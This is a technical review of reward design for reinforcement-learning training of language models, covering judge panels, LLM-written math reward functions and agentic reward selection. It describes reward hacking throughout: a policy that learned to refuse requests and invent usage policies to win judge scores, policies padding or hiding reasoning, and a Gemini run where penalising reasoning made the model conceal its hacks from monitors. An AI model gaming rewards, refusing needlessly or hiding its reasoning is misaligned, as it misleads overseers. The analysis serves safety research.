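There is also a choice about when to add the terms together. Plain GRPO adds them first and normalises the total, so it can't distinguish responses that reach the same total in different ways. *JudgePanel* (2026), a system that trains a judge on several rewards at once, uses a variant called GDPO, which normalises each term separately:

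A_k = (R_k − mean(R_k)) / std(R_k)

It then adds these advantages with the weights applied and normalises the sum over the whole batch. This preserves more information but doesn't fix bad weights. If the two responses in the table form a group, each term on which they differ gives +1 to one and −1 to the other. The correct response gets 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 − 0.5 = −0.5 and the wrong one gets +0.5. For the correct response to score higher, α now has to exceed 1.5, because a 0.3 difference in similarity counts as much as the difference between a right and a wrong answer.

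### What the experiment found

Yang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a small model with about 494 million parameters, on 3,800 mathematics problems from the NuminaMath-TIR dataset. They compared teams of two agents (Data Analyzer and Data Optimizer), three (adding the Quality Assessor) and four (adding the Data Synthesizer). Each team had one version that used the ranker ("rerank" below) and one that used embedding similarity ("emb").

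GSM8K is a set of primary-school word problems, and Math is a harder set. The other four columns are categories of RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models.

| Training | GSM8K | Math | Reasoning | Safety | Chat Hard | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.08% | 0.139 | 0.598 | 0.561 | 0.561 | 0.193 |
| Plain GRPO | 19.64% | 0.149 | 0.659 | 0.553 | 0.557 | 0.190 |
| Two agents, rerank | 22.16% | 0.136 | 0.423 | 0.566 | 0.545 | 0.182 |
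| Two agents, emb | 22.33% | 0.131 | 0.567 | 0.536 | 0.561 | 0.198 |
| Three agents, rerank | 22.87% | 0.143 | 0.398 | 0.538 | 0.567 | 0.190 |
| Three agents, emb | 23.15% | 0.141 | 0.637 | 0.570 | 0.532 | 0.199 |
| Four agents, rerank | 29.87% | 0.192 | 0.610 | 0.527 | 0.568 | 0.182 |
| Four agents, emb | 27.60% | 0.152 | 0.578 | 0.573 | 0.557 | 0.179 |

The GSM8K results are the best evidence for CRM. Every team beat plain GRPO, and accuracy rose with each added agent. The four-agent rerank version led plain GRPO by about ten points. GSM8K has 1,319 test questions, so luck in the choice of questions could explain a gap of two or three points, but hardly a ten-point gap.

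On Math, every team of two or three agents scored slightly below plain GRPO's 0.149. With four agents, the rerank version scored 0.192, while the emb version scored 0.152, about the same as plain GRPO.

On RewardBench's reasoning category, all six versions of CRM did worse than plain GRPO. The version with the best mathematics scores got 0.610, only a little above the untrained model, while GRPO got 0.659. With three agents, CRM's scores ranged from 0.398 to 0.637 depending only on which overall score the team used.

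Safety and Chat Hard hardly changed. On Chat, every model in the table scored below 0.2, although RewardBench has models pick the better of two responses, so guessing should score about 0.5. A model could score above 0.8 by reversing those choices, so a scoring fault seems more likely than a lack of ability. Yang and colleagues also don't explain how they tested a policy on a benchmark meant for reward models. I would therefore give these four columns little weight, including the reasoning column that counts against CRM.

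### Problems with the evidence

The untrained model's accuracy of 0.08% means that it answered one of the 1,319 GSM8K questions correctly. According to the *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024), the same model scores 49.6% on GSM8K and 34.4% on MATH. Both scores are well above those of every trained model in the table.

The most likely explanation is formatting. Yang and colleagues used a system prompt that requires tags around the reasoning and the answer, and the untrained model probably didn't put its answers where the grader looked for them. If so, much of the rise from 0.08% to 19.64% came from learning to use the tags. This might also explain some of CRM's lead over plain GRPO, since CRM rewards the tags directly and the paper doesn't describe the reward that plain GRPO used. Qwen's developers used their own prompts and grading, so the two sets of figures aren't strictly comparable. But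 the experiment doesn't show that CRM made the model better at mathematics.

In the comparison of team sizes, most of the improvement came with the Data Synthesizer, which raised GSM8K accuracy by 7.0 points in the rerank version and 4.5 in the emb version. This agent adds new material to training, so the gain may be due to better data instead of an extra scorer. Adding the Quality Assessor, which judges reasoning, raised accuracy by only 0.7 and 0.8 points, which is within the range of chance.

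Yang and colleagues don't report the weights, the function F or the random seeds, which a reader would need to repeat the experiment, and they don't report any repeated runs. In their equations, a value network that predicts the reward helps train the policy, but their experiments use GRPO, which doesn't use one. The results also have no row for a single reward model, which CRM is supposed to replace.

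Yang and colleagues also changed the paper between the first version, posted on 20 November 2025, and the fourth, posted on 5 January 2026. An earlier version labelled the plain GRPO row "MARM", the name of the method. The January version's GRPO label is surely right, because the row is identical for two, three and four agents. The earlier version also said that adding the third agent raised the rerank version's reasoning score from 0.639 to 0.689, but its table showed a fall from 0.423 to 0.398. The abstract on the listing page still describes a new benchmark called rewardBench. The January text dropped that claim, and RewardBench was already the name of a public benchmark by other researchers.

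The most important gap is that Yang and colleagues present CRM partly as a defence against reward hacking but never measure hacking. CRM computes the exact accuracy of every response, so with little extra work they could have plotted accuracy next to the total reward to see whether the reward kept rising after accuracy stalled. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) made this kind of comparison for a policy of the same size, also on GSM8K. It used GRPO with a language-model judge as the reward and measured accuracy on 200 held-out problems every five to ten steps. The judge accepted more and more answers while accuracy stayed flat or fell.

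Yang and colleagues also did not test the reward before training. With the invented weights above, measuring the selection error on a few hundred stored responses would have revealed the problem in seconds.

### Why several scorers should be harder to fool

Even if this experiment is weak, the idea behind it might still be good. The argument that a team of scorers resists gaming better than a single one has four premises:

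1. Each scorer usually gives a bad response a low score.
2. The scorers make their mistakes independently, so a response that fools one of them is no more likely than any other to fool the next.
3. The aggregator lets the scorers that are right outweigh the one that is wrong.
4. All of this stays true for the responses that the policy writes after training against the team.

If the premises hold, the benefit is large. If three scorers each accept 20% of wrong answers, a majority would accept about 10% of them, and all three would accept only 0.8%.

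Even if CRM's scorers err independently, the argument that many judges are more reliable than one doesn't apply, because each scorer checks a different requirement. A format check, for example, gives a wrong answer full marks if the tags are in place. Only the accuracy term directly assesses whether the answer is right, so the other scorers can't correct its errors, and they can outweigh its correct judgments. The extra scorers can still be useful, since the repetition penalty may stop an exploit that the accuracy check would miss.

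It does apply to a panel of judges who all assess the same quality, and there the independence premise is the weak one.

### How much independence a panel has

Researchers first tried the idea on reward models. As Afrin and Shihab recount in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026), two 2023 studies, one by Coste and colleagues and one by Eisenstein and colleagues, found that using a group of reward models often reduces reward hacking. They combined the models' scores by averaging them, taking the lowest, or subtracting a penalty when the models disagreed. Ramé and colleagues later averaged the models' parameters instead of their scores. Eisenstein and colleagues also found that groups worked better when their members already differed before training on human preferences, but that all members still shared some errors, which policies could exploit.

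A formula shows why adding members stops helping. Suppose J judges have errors of equal variance σ², with an average correlation ρ between any two of them. The variance of their average error is

σ² × (1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J)

If the judges' errors are independent, ρ is 0 and the variance falls to σ²/J, which approaches zero as judges are added. If ρ is 0.5, four judges reduce the variance to 0.625σ², and adding more cannot bring it below 0.5σ².

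*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the same formula to nine models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, and the majority view of 100 people was taken as the correct answer. The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.391, so the panel was equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 independent judges. At that correlation, even an unlimited panel would be equivalent to only 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. Independent errors would produce fewer than one such item. On one of the three datasets, the panel scored 77.7% while its best member scored 84.2%.

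Judges can agree because they share the same error, so agreement among them is not a reliable sign of safety. Afrin and Shihab prove that a designer cannot detect such an error from the scores alone. Suppose every judge overrates a response by the same amount h. Their scores are then identical to those they would give, without error, to a response that really was better by h. A designer needs outside evidence, such as an answer key, to tell the two cases apart. CRM lists agreement among the agents as one of its enhanced rewards. This term rewards shared mistakes as readily as correct judgments.

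Still, panels help somewhat. Afrin and Shihab had a small model write 32 answers to each of 120 GSM8K problems and let judges pick the best. Using five judges instead of one raised the share of correct picks by 2.8 percentage points (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8) and made the judges' scores less inflated. None of the more complex ways of combining the scores clearly beat a plain average. But this test only selects among existing answers, while a policy in training can learn to produce answers that the panel overrates.

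### Panels as training rewards

In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model answer GSM8K problems and judge its own answers without an answer key, then trained it on pairs of accepted and rejected answers. The share of answers the model accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while its accuracy, measured by an exact check not used in training, went from 21% to 20%.

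Zhou then had judges from other model families assess the wrong answers. The last row of the table is the product of the three individual rates, which is the rate at which a panel requiring unanimity would accept wrong answers if its members erred independently.

| Who has to accept | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the policy itself | 65% | 91% |
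| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| All three | 44% | 55% |
| All three, if independent | 24% | 47% |

Before training, the panel's main weakness was shared errors. It accepted 44% of wrong answers, while independent judges with the same individual error rates would have accepted 24%. After training, the correlation mattered much less, because even independent judges with the new error rates would have accepted 47%. Training had made the wrong answers more convincing to all three judges, including two that had no part in it. The fourth premise therefore fails here as much as the second, because a panel's error rates on the original policy are a poor guide to its error rates on the trained one. This was the mildest of three training runs, and across them the panel accepted an average of 65% of wrong answers after training.

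When Zhou trained a policy using the panel's unanimous acceptance as the reward, the policy still learned to exploit it, and a judge outside the panel became even easier to fool. Zhou attributes this to all the judges responding to how plausible an answer looks. If each judge is more likely to accept an answer that looks more plausible, so is any panel in which an extra vote to accept never causes a rejection, including panels that use majority voting, unanimity or averaging.

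The size of the effect depends on how often the policy is wrong. Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by preventing the policy from writing out its reasoning. With reasoning allowed, accuracy was 76% to 88%, and the gap between acceptance and accuracy shrank to 9 to 13 points. The policy in the CRM experiment got at most 30% of GSM8K problems right, so it would have been at risk of a large gap if judges alone had supplied its reward.

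Exploits can also work on judges much stronger than the one used in training. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy with a 4-billion-parameter judge that reasons before it scores. The policy learned to refuse the request, invent a usage policy that the request supposedly broke, and add a note praising the refusal. This earned high scores from the far larger gpt-oss-120b and won about 90% of creative-writing comparisons against Gemini 2.0 Flash, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. The gpt-oss-120b result is less surprising, because the small judge had learned from that model's scores and reasoning. GPT-4.1 had no such connection to the small judge, so adding it to a panel would probably not have stopped this exploit.

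Judges can also share a tendency to reject correct answers. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) trained models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". A correct answer scored 1, a wrong one 0 and "I don't know" 0.5. A judge decided which answers were correct. They made the judges strict because models trained with lenient ones learned to answer every question.

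The strict judges doubted correct answers about the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia. Only twelve of the 750 training questions were ones of this type that the untrained model got right. That was enough for the models to learn to refuse the whole category, including questions they had answered correctly before training. A majority vote of five judges didn't prevent it:

| Reward | Known capitals refused, Qwen model | Known capitals refused, Llama model |
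|---|---|---|
| Four judges, each used alone | 53–82% | 89–98% |
| Majority vote of five judges | 85% | 95% |
| Answer key | 0% | 2% |

The panel damaged the Qwen model more than any of the four judges did alone. Although the judges came from different developers, when one rejected a correct answer, at least two of the other three also rejected it in 76 to 88% of cases. The loss did not show in the models' overall accuracy or their rate of saying "I don't know". Yue and Vance recommend checking the judge before training by collecting the answers that the untrained model gives consistently, having the judge score them, and counting the rejections for each type of question.

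Zhou found that making a single judge independent of the answer it was checking worked better than adding judges. When the judge had to commit to its own answer before comparing it with the policy's, it accepted 1.2% of the wrong answers. When it was only told to recompute the solution while checking, it accepted 71.9%. A judge that commits first can accept a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake, so its false acceptance rate can't exceed its own error rate on those problems. When this method was used as the training reward, false acceptances stayed at zero. But the judge needs a final answer to compare with its own, so the method works for problems where an answer key would also work, and it doesn't check the quality of the argument.

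## A language model that writes fifty reward functions for mathematics

When a question has an answer key, a program can check the final answer, so training needs no judge. But this check gives no credit for good working, so designers often add other terms to the reward. In *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning*, Ahmadi, Sharif and Banad (2026) had a language model write fifty candidates for such a term and trained a policy on each. Their search applies much the same loop as Eureka's to school mathematics instead of robots.

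Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, writes all the rewards. Ordinary programs do the testing, training and ranking. The search therefore lacks most of the agents in a multi-agent design, such as a second model to criticise the code or study the trained policies. The finished rewards are short Python functions, so computing them during training requires no learned model.

### The search, step by step

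The policy is Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which has about three billion parameters. To make fifty training runs feasible, Ahmadi and colleagues compressed its parameters to 4 bits each, froze them, and trained only small added matrices, a technique called low-rank adaptation (LoRA). The matrices hold about 83 million numbers, or 2.8% of the total. The policy has to put its reasoning inside one pair of tags and its final answer inside another. The questions come from GSM8K, which has 7,473 training questions.

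The search runs for five rounds, each with the same steps:

1. Kimi K2 receives 20 training questions with their answers, an example of a reward function, and the names of the rewards it has already written. It writes ten new functions.
2. A sandbox, which is a closed environment for running untrusted code, tests each function.
3. For each function that passes, a program trains a fresh copy of the policy with GRPO for 500 steps, using four responses per question. The reward is the new function's score plus the scores of three fixed rewards.
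4. Each trained policy answers all 1,319 test questions, and the program ranks the rewards by the results.
5. The ranking goes into the next prompt as one line per reward, with its name, round and scores. The prompt also tells Kimi K2 to look for aspects of mathematical reasoning that earlier rewards did not cover.

One training run takes 40 to 50 minutes, and the whole search takes about 40 hours on a single consumer graphics card. Afterwards, Ahmadi and colleagues combined some of the rewards into ensembles by adding their scores with equal weights.

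The sandbox has four stages. The first examines the code without running it and rejects any function that imports modules outside a short approved list. The second runs the code with most of Python's built-in functions removed. The third rebuilds the function in an environment that contains only the text-matching and mathematics modules and the names of the tags. The fourth calls the function on dummy inputs and checks that it returns a list of numbers of the right length. The sandbox also rejects any function that tries to replace one of the three fixed rewards.

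These stages protect the computer and prevent crashes, but they don't test whether a function scores good responses above bad ones, and three of the fifty functions turned out to be ruinous. Kimi K2 wrote fifty functions and fifty reached the ranking, so the sandbox may not have rejected any, though it's also possible that rejected functions were replaced.

#### What the ranking measures

Ahmadi and colleagues rank the rewards by F1, a standard way to combine precision and recall. Let T be the number of correct answers, W the number of wrong ones, and U the number of responses from which the program can't extract an answer. They define precision as T / (T + W) and recall as T / (T + U), which gives

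F1 = 2T / (2T + W + U)

Every test question falls into one of the three groups, so T + W + U is always 1,319. If a is accuracy, the share of all questions answered correctly, the formula becomes

F1 = 2a / (1 + a)

F1 is then accuracy on a different scale, so it ranks the rewards in the same order. Ahmadi and colleagues chose it to balance correctness against following the format, but under this formula a wrong answer and an unreadable one lower the score equally. F1 also makes the results look higher, since an F1 of 0.609 corresponds to an accuracy of 43.8%, and 0.795 corresponds to 66.0%.

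#### The three fixed rewards

Two of the fixed rewards check the format. One gives 3 points if both pairs of tags are in place. The other gives 0.5 points for each of the four tags that appears exactly once and subtracts 1 point for each that doesn't. The last fixed reward checks the answer and gives 3 points for an exact match, 0.9 for an answer within 10% of the correct one, 0.5 for one within 20%, −1.5 for any other wrong answer and −2.5 if it finds no answer.

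| Response | Format rewards | Answer check | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, with all tags | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| Within 10%, with all tags | 5 | 0.9 | 5.9 |
| Wrong by more than 20%, with all tags | 5 | −1.5 | 3.5 |
| No tags | −4 | −2.5 | −6.5 |

Adding the tags to a wrong response raises its reward by 10 points, and then correcting the answer adds only 4.5 more. The reward therefore strongly favors learning the format first.

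### A reward for writing three lines

The best single reward of the fifty, thinking_steps_count, counts the non-empty lines in the reasoning. Three or more lines earn 3 points, two earn 2, one earns 1, and an empty or missing reasoning block loses 1 point. The function receives the correct answer as an input but doesn't use it, so three lines of nonsense earn the full 3 points.

Such a reward can still help when used with an answer check, because it can separate responses that the fixed rewards score equally. If all four responses to a question have the tags and are wrong by more than 20%, the fixed rewards give each 3.5 points. If one response has three lines of reasoning and the others have one each, adding the line count brings the totals to 6.5, 4.5, 4.5 and 4.5, and the three-line response gets an advantage of +1.73.

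That push is useful if writing out the steps makes correct answers more likely. It usually does in arithmetic, because a model can use every number it has already written when it picks the next word. *GRPO Training Dynamics for Small Language Models* (2026) gives an example from another model, Deepseek-LLM-7B-Chat. Before training, the model answered $150,000 when asked about the profit on a repaired house. After training, it wrote out an intermediate sum before subtracting and got the correct answer, $70,000.

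The bonus for reasoning lines is also fairly small and stops at three lines, so the policy gains nothing by adding more. A correct answer after one line of reasoning scores 8 + 1 = 9, while a badly wrong answer after three lines scores 3.5 + 3 = 6.5. Even a wrong answer within 10% of the correct one scores only 8.9 with three lines. Among responses with all the tags and at least one line of reasoning, a correct one always scores higher than a wrong one. The only exception is an empty reasoning block, which reduces a correct answer to 7 points.

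Researchers also write rewards of this type by hand. For example, *GRPO and Reflection Reward for Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) supplements the usual accuracy and format rewards with one for re-examining the model's own reasoning.

### Why some of the rewards were ruinous

The three best of the fifty rewards score the form of the written reasoning, but the three worst also score the reasoning block. The table shows two of the best, the three worst, and the highest-ranked reward that also checks the answer.

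| Reward | What it pays for | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| thinking_steps_count | Up to three lines of reasoning | 0.787 |
| thinking_has_calc | At least one written calculation | 0.786 |
| step_by_step_accuracy | A correct answer, with more for written calculations | 0.779 |
| thinking_length_range | Reasoning of 100 to 400 characters (+3, otherwise −1) | 0.172 |
| thinking_no_answer_leak | Reasoning that doesn't contain the correct answer (+1, otherwise −1) | 0.105 |
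| efficiency_vs_accuracy | A correct answer, with most for 30 words of reasoning or fewer | 0.059 |

Kimi K2 wrote the reward function thinking_no_answer_leak to stop the policy from copying the answer into its reasoning. But sound reasoning normally arrives at the answer, so the function penalizes sound reasoning too. According to Ahmadi and colleagues, the policy learned to avoid writing the correct number while reasoning and then guessed at the end. Accuracy fell to 5.5%.

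The totals alone would not have predicted this, because correct responses still score higher than wrong ones, as they did with the line count. A correct response whose reasoning contains the answer scores 8 − 1 = 7, and a badly wrong one whose reasoning avoids it scores 3.5 + 1 = 4.5. The damage probably came from the groups in which all four answers were right or all four were wrong. Scores in those groups often differed only in the new reward, and dividing by the standard deviation turned that difference into a full-strength training signal against writing the number, a habit that can make correct responses rare.

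Ahmadi and colleagues attribute all three failures to strong penalties that apply whether or not the answer is correct. This explanation fits the length range and the leak penalty, but not efficiency_vs_accuracy, which they describe as giving its bonus only for correct answers. They say that the policy shifted to very short reasoning before it could solve any problems. But the same model reached 43.8% with the fixed rewards alone, so correct answers can't have been very rare at the start. The trained policy gave a readable answer to 99.3% of the questions, but 1,270 of those answers were wrong. It wrote almost no reasoning, and it is unclear why training shortened the reasoning that much.

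#### What other agents could have caught

A critic that read the code before training, like the one in Auto MC-Reward, might well have stopped the leak penalty by checking how it scores correct reasoning that ends with the answer. It might also have flagged that a 400-character limit cuts off the working on harder problems. An analyser that read the trained policy's responses could have reported that the reasoning had become almost empty. Kimi K2 received neither kind of comment. After a failure, it received only the reward's name and its poor score, with no explanation.

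CARD's test, which takes little compute and checks whether correct stored responses score higher than incorrect ones, would have been of limited help here. If a designer tests each new function alone, the leak penalty correctly fails, but the line count would fail too. At least 90% of responses from the policy trained on the line count had three or more lines, so right and wrong answers mostly tie at 3 points. If the designer instead tests the total with the fixed rewards included, both functions pass. efficiency_vs_accuracy would probably pass both versions of the test, since it rewards correct answers. In this case, only the training runs separated the best reward from the worst ones.

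### How much the search gained

Every row below adds the named rewards to the three fixed ones.

| Rewards added | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.609 | 43.8% |
| Candidates from round 1, average | 0.596 | |
| Candidates from round 5, average | 0.632 | |
| Best single reward (line count) | 0.787 | 64.9% |
| Three best rewards together | 0.738 | 58.5% |
| One reward from each round (best ensemble) | 0.795 | 66.0% |
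| The same ensemble, average of three seeds | 0.785 | 64.6% |
| Worst single reward | 0.059 | 3.0% |
| Five rewards drawn at random | 0.047 | 2.4% |

The average generated reward adds almost nothing. In rounds 1 and 3 the average score was below that of the fixed rewards alone, and in round 5 it was 0.023 above. Most of the fifty scored between 0.55 and 0.65. Six scored above 0.75, and the whole benefit of the search comes from those six. Kimi K2 therefore does not write good rewards reliably. The search works because it trains on all fifty and keeps the few that help.

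Combining rewards did not clearly improve on the best single reward. Ahmadi and colleagues conclude that ensembles give a stronger training signal than any single reward, citing the ensemble that scored 0.795. But that was the highest of its three seeds, which averaged 0.785 with a standard deviation of 0.013 and a low of 0.771. The line count alone scored 0.787 in a single run. The five ensembles with five or more rewards and 500 training steps were statistically indistinguishable from one another.

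Training for 500 steps may be too short to rank the rewards reliably. With a batch of four, the policy sees at most 2,000 of the 7,473 training questions. An ensemble of five rewards trained for 300 steps scored 0.743, well below ensembles of similar size trained for 500, so accuracy was probably still rising. In the RHyVE experiments on robots, longer trials sometimes reversed a ranking. Ahmadi and colleagues propose training the top five rewards for 2,000 steps to test whether their ranking holds.

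### Did the ranked feedback help?

Ahmadi and colleagues argue that the feedback between rounds drives the gain, citing first the rise in average F1 from 0.596 to 0.632. One very bad reward can change a round's average by more than that 0.036 difference. Replacing a typical candidate at 0.60 with one at 0.059 lowers the average of ten by 0.054, so one more such failure in round 1 than in round 5 could alone explain the rise. The medians, which a single failure hardly affects, also rose apart from a dip in round 3, so the improvement may be real. But the search had no control in which Kimi K2 wrote fifty rewards without seeing any scores, and the model might have found the same six good ones that way.

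The other evidence is the random set of five, which scored 0.047. Ahmadi and colleagues take this as proof that the feedback loop produces the gain and that simply adding more rewards does not. There are two problems with this inference. First, they drew only one random set, and it happened to contain efficiency_vs_accuracy, which scored 0.059 on its own. They themselves name that reward as the main cause of the collapse. The chance that five rewards drawn from fifty include none of the three ruinous ones is

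(45 × 44 × 43) / (50 × 49 × 48) ≈ 0.72

So about 72% of random sets would have avoided all three, and nobody knows how well those sets would do. Second, the random set came from the same pool of fifty, so the feedback loop had shaped its members as much as those of the best ensemble. The comparison can show that the choice among finished rewards matters, but not whether feedback improved the writing of them.

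#### Choosing on the test set

The search used the GSM8K test questions to rank the candidate reward functions, to produce the scores given back to Kimi K2, and to compare the ensembles. The final results come from the same questions rather than a held-out set, so some of the winners' lead is bound to be luck.

By a rough calculation, if all fifty rewards were equally good, the best would still appear, on average, close to five percentage points above the mean by chance. With 1,319 questions and an accuracy near 65%, the choice of questions gives a standard error of about 1.3 points. The three runs of the best ensemble had a standard deviation of 1.7 points. Together these give a standard deviation of about 2.1 points, and the highest of fifty scores would on average be about 2.25 standard deviations above the mean. The true figure is probably lower, because every candidate faced the same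 questions and a lucky set would have helped them all.

The line count's 21-point lead over the fixed rewards is too large for selection to explain most of it, but selection can easily explain the order among the top six and the small gaps between ensembles. The leak back to Kimi K2 is also less serious than it sounds, since the model received only summary scores and a line counter can't store answers. Still, the problem was avoidable, because the training runs used at most 2,000 of the training questions and thousands more could have been used for ranking.

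Testing on another benchmark would have been even more informative. The fifty functions are written for the same tags and a numerical answer, so Ahmadi and colleagues would have to rewrite parts of the code for tasks without them.

### Format or reasoning

As with the Collaborative Reward Model, some of the gain may come from presenting answers in a form that the grader accepts, which raises accuracy even when the reasoning was already right. *GRPO Training Dynamics for Small Language Models* describes a problem that Nemotron-Mini-4B solved correctly before training, getting $18, but the model ended with a malformed "1}", which the grader read as 1. After training, the model gave a correctly formatted 18.

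In their supplement, Ahmadi and colleagues measure part of this effect by regrading some policies with a flexible method that looks for a number anywhere in the response when the answer tags fail.

| Rewards added | Strict accuracy | Flexible accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One from each round | 66.0% | 67.3% |
| Five best | 65.1% | 67.2% |
| Line count alone | 64.9% | 66.9% |
| Three best | 58.5% | 67.7% |

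The ensemble of the three best rewards looked clearly worse than the others under strict grading because of problems with tags, but it came out slightly ahead under flexible grading.

Neither the paper nor the supplement gives a flexible score for the policy trained on the fixed rewards alone, so the 22-point gain over that policy can't be divided exactly into format and reasoning. Most of the other policies had a recall above 0.8. If this one did too, its accuracy of 43.8% implies that at most about 11% of its responses had no readable answer. Even if all of those were really correct, its flexible accuracy would be about 55%, 12 points below the best ensemble, so at least half of the gain would come from giving the right number more often. This bound doesn't cover answers like "1}", where the grader finds an answer but misreads it.

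Ahmadi and colleagues also don't report a score for the policy before training. NVIDIA's model card lists 77.7% on GSM8K for the same model, which is higher than any policy from the search achieved. That score isn't directly comparable with theirs, because NVIDIA used a prompt with eight worked examples, while Ahmadi and colleagues required their own tags and compressed the model. Still, the most likely explanation is that their setup lowered the model's performance and the better rewards recovered much of the loss.

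The comparison with other small models is weak for the same reason. Ahmadi and colleagues report that their trained policy scored 66.0% and beat five models of two to four billion parameters that they used as published. One of these, the four-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5, scored 44.9%, while the older Qwen 3 of the same size scored 63.4%. The newer model's much lower score suggests that the test conditions affected the results considerably.

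### Was the policy padding its reasoning?

A policy could obviously earn a reward for three lines by padding, and Ahmadi and colleagues checked for this. On the test questions, the policy trained on the line count wrote an average of 6.13 lines of reasoning, with 6.47 in correct responses and 5.51 in wrong ones. A calculation such as "12 + 5" appeared in 63% of the lines in correct responses and 51% of those in wrong ones. They argue that a policy padding with empty content would show similar numbers for right and wrong answers, or more lines in the wrong ones, and conclude that the evidence doesn't support the simplest form of padding.

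This comparison can't rule out padding. Suppose correct responses averaged 4.47 lines before training and wrong ones 3.51, and the policy then learned to add two useless lines to every response. The averages would become 6.47 and 5.51, exactly as observed, because equal padding doesn't change the difference between them. The share of lines with a calculation would fall, but it could easily remain higher in correct responses.

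The average of six lines isn't strong evidence either. Ahmadi and colleagues point out that this is well above the three lines the reward requires, but the policy would also exceed three lines if it had already been writing six before training. In that case, it would have had almost nothing to learn from the reward, and the 21-point gain would be hard to explain.

To find out what the reward changed, a researcher would compare three policies on the same questions: the untrained policy, one trained on the fixed rewards alone, and one trained with the line count. If the untrained policy wrote one or two lines and the line count led to both longer reasoning and more correct answers, the extra lines were probably useful. If the number of lines increased but flexible accuracy did not, the policy was padding. Saved checkpoints would show which changed first, and deleting or scrambling some of the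 lines before the policy writes its answer would show whether it uses them. The supplement says that 80% of the responses had between three and ten lines, but it gives no line counts for either comparison policy. It also says that the audit can't exclude subtler forms of gaming.

### Rewards that change what the reasoning reveals

Rewards on written reasoning carry a further risk, because developers also use that text to see what a model is doing. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run at Google in which a penalty for shortcuts (reward hacking) accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. The model could therefore reduce the penalty by hacking less or by mentioning it less in its reasoning.

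*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes the measurements from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Over the course of training, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features associated with hacking became 26% more frequent in its solutions. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of hacks also grew by 26%, the number of unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled.

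Anyone who monitored only the reasoning would have concluded that the problem was shrinking. In a comparable run where the reasoning no longer affected the penalty, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the decline. This was a small run that Google analysed afterwards and did not use for any released model, so the exact percentages may not carry over to other training. Dragan and Popa cite the case as a reason Google doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

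The leak penalty in the mathematics search had a similar effect on a smaller scale, since it trained the policy to keep the correct number out of its reasoning. The line count is less worrying because it rewards layout whatever the lines contain, so the policy gains nothing by hiding a particular thought. But rewarding any feature of the reasoning makes that feature less useful as evidence. The padding audit treated written calculations as a sign of real work, which was reasonable for a policy that had earned nothing extra for them. The ensemble of the five best rewards includes thinking_has_calc, which rewards written calculations directly, so the same audit would tell us much less about a policy trained with that ensemble.

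## Agents that choose or build a reward for each question

The fifty rewards in the mathematics search all scored one kind of question, school problems with a numerical answer. Developers usually train a general model on a mixture of tasks, and a function that compares numbers can't score a translation. In *RLAR*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026) have language-model agents pick a suitable reward for each question from a library and build a new one when nothing fits. While the Collaborative Reward Model adds up the same set of scores for every response, RLAR uses one scorer per question. That scorer can be an exact program for one question and a learned reward model for the next, so how much the system relies on reward models depends on what the agents choose.

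### From a question to a score

Each tool in the library is a function that takes a question, a response and a reference answer, and returns a number. The library starts with only one tool, a general reward model called Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B (SkyLlama). The agents run on GPT-5.

Suppose the first question asks how much a shop earns in five days if it sells 12 pens a day at $2 each. The reference answer is 120. A router, a language model prompted to choose among the tools, reads the question and the tool descriptions and finds no suitable tool in the library. A second agent then lists up to five ways to score such answers, chooses one, such as an exact match of the final number, and writes it as a Python function. If the function passes a test module called EvalTool, the system adds it to the library with a short description. The new tool gives 1 to a response that ends in 120 and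 0 to one that ends in 24. The router can select the same tool for the next arithmetic problem, without any new code.

The next question might ask for a French translation of an English sentence. Many translations would be correct, so exact matching wouldn't work. Instead, an agent searches Hugging Face, a public repository of models. It keeps results with "Reward" or "RM" in their names, drops chat models and anything else that writes text instead of returning a score, and ranks the rest. It then downloads a model with fewer than ten billion parameters, reads the documentation and writes the code to run it. For translation, the agent found Seed-X-RM-7B, which scored most of the translations. When a search finds nothing, which happened mostly with essay writing and filling in missing text, the system falls back on SkyLlama.

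GRPO compares responses to the same question, so the same tool must score all of them. If one response got 0.8 from one tool and another got 12 from a different tool, the advantages would be meaningless. The router therefore has to choose one tool per question, even though it is formally defined to take the response as an input too.

### What a new tool has to pass

For a program, EvalTool analyses the code, then calls the function once on a made-up question, response and reference to check that it returns a number without an error. Of the 118 functions the agents wrote, 112 ran successfully. For a downloaded reward model, EvalTool compares the description in the library with the model's original documentation. The search agent found 21 candidates and deployed ten. Most of the others were the wrong type of model, too large or poorly documented.

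Like the sandbox in the mathematics search, EvalTool doesn't test whether a tool scores good responses above bad ones. A function that returns the length of the response would pass, and so would an answer check with its comparison reversed, which gives 1 to every wrong answer. The 118 functions include Length_Expansion, Keyword_Presence and Readability. A policy could probably satisfy all three without answering any better, and EvalTool doesn't search for such exploits.

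A basic ranking test would have been easy to add, because every question comes with a reference answer. For each of twenty questions, the module could have the tool score the question's own reference answer and one from a different question, then check that the first scores higher. A tool that only measures length would get about half of these comparisons right, and one that scores in reverse would get almost all of them wrong.

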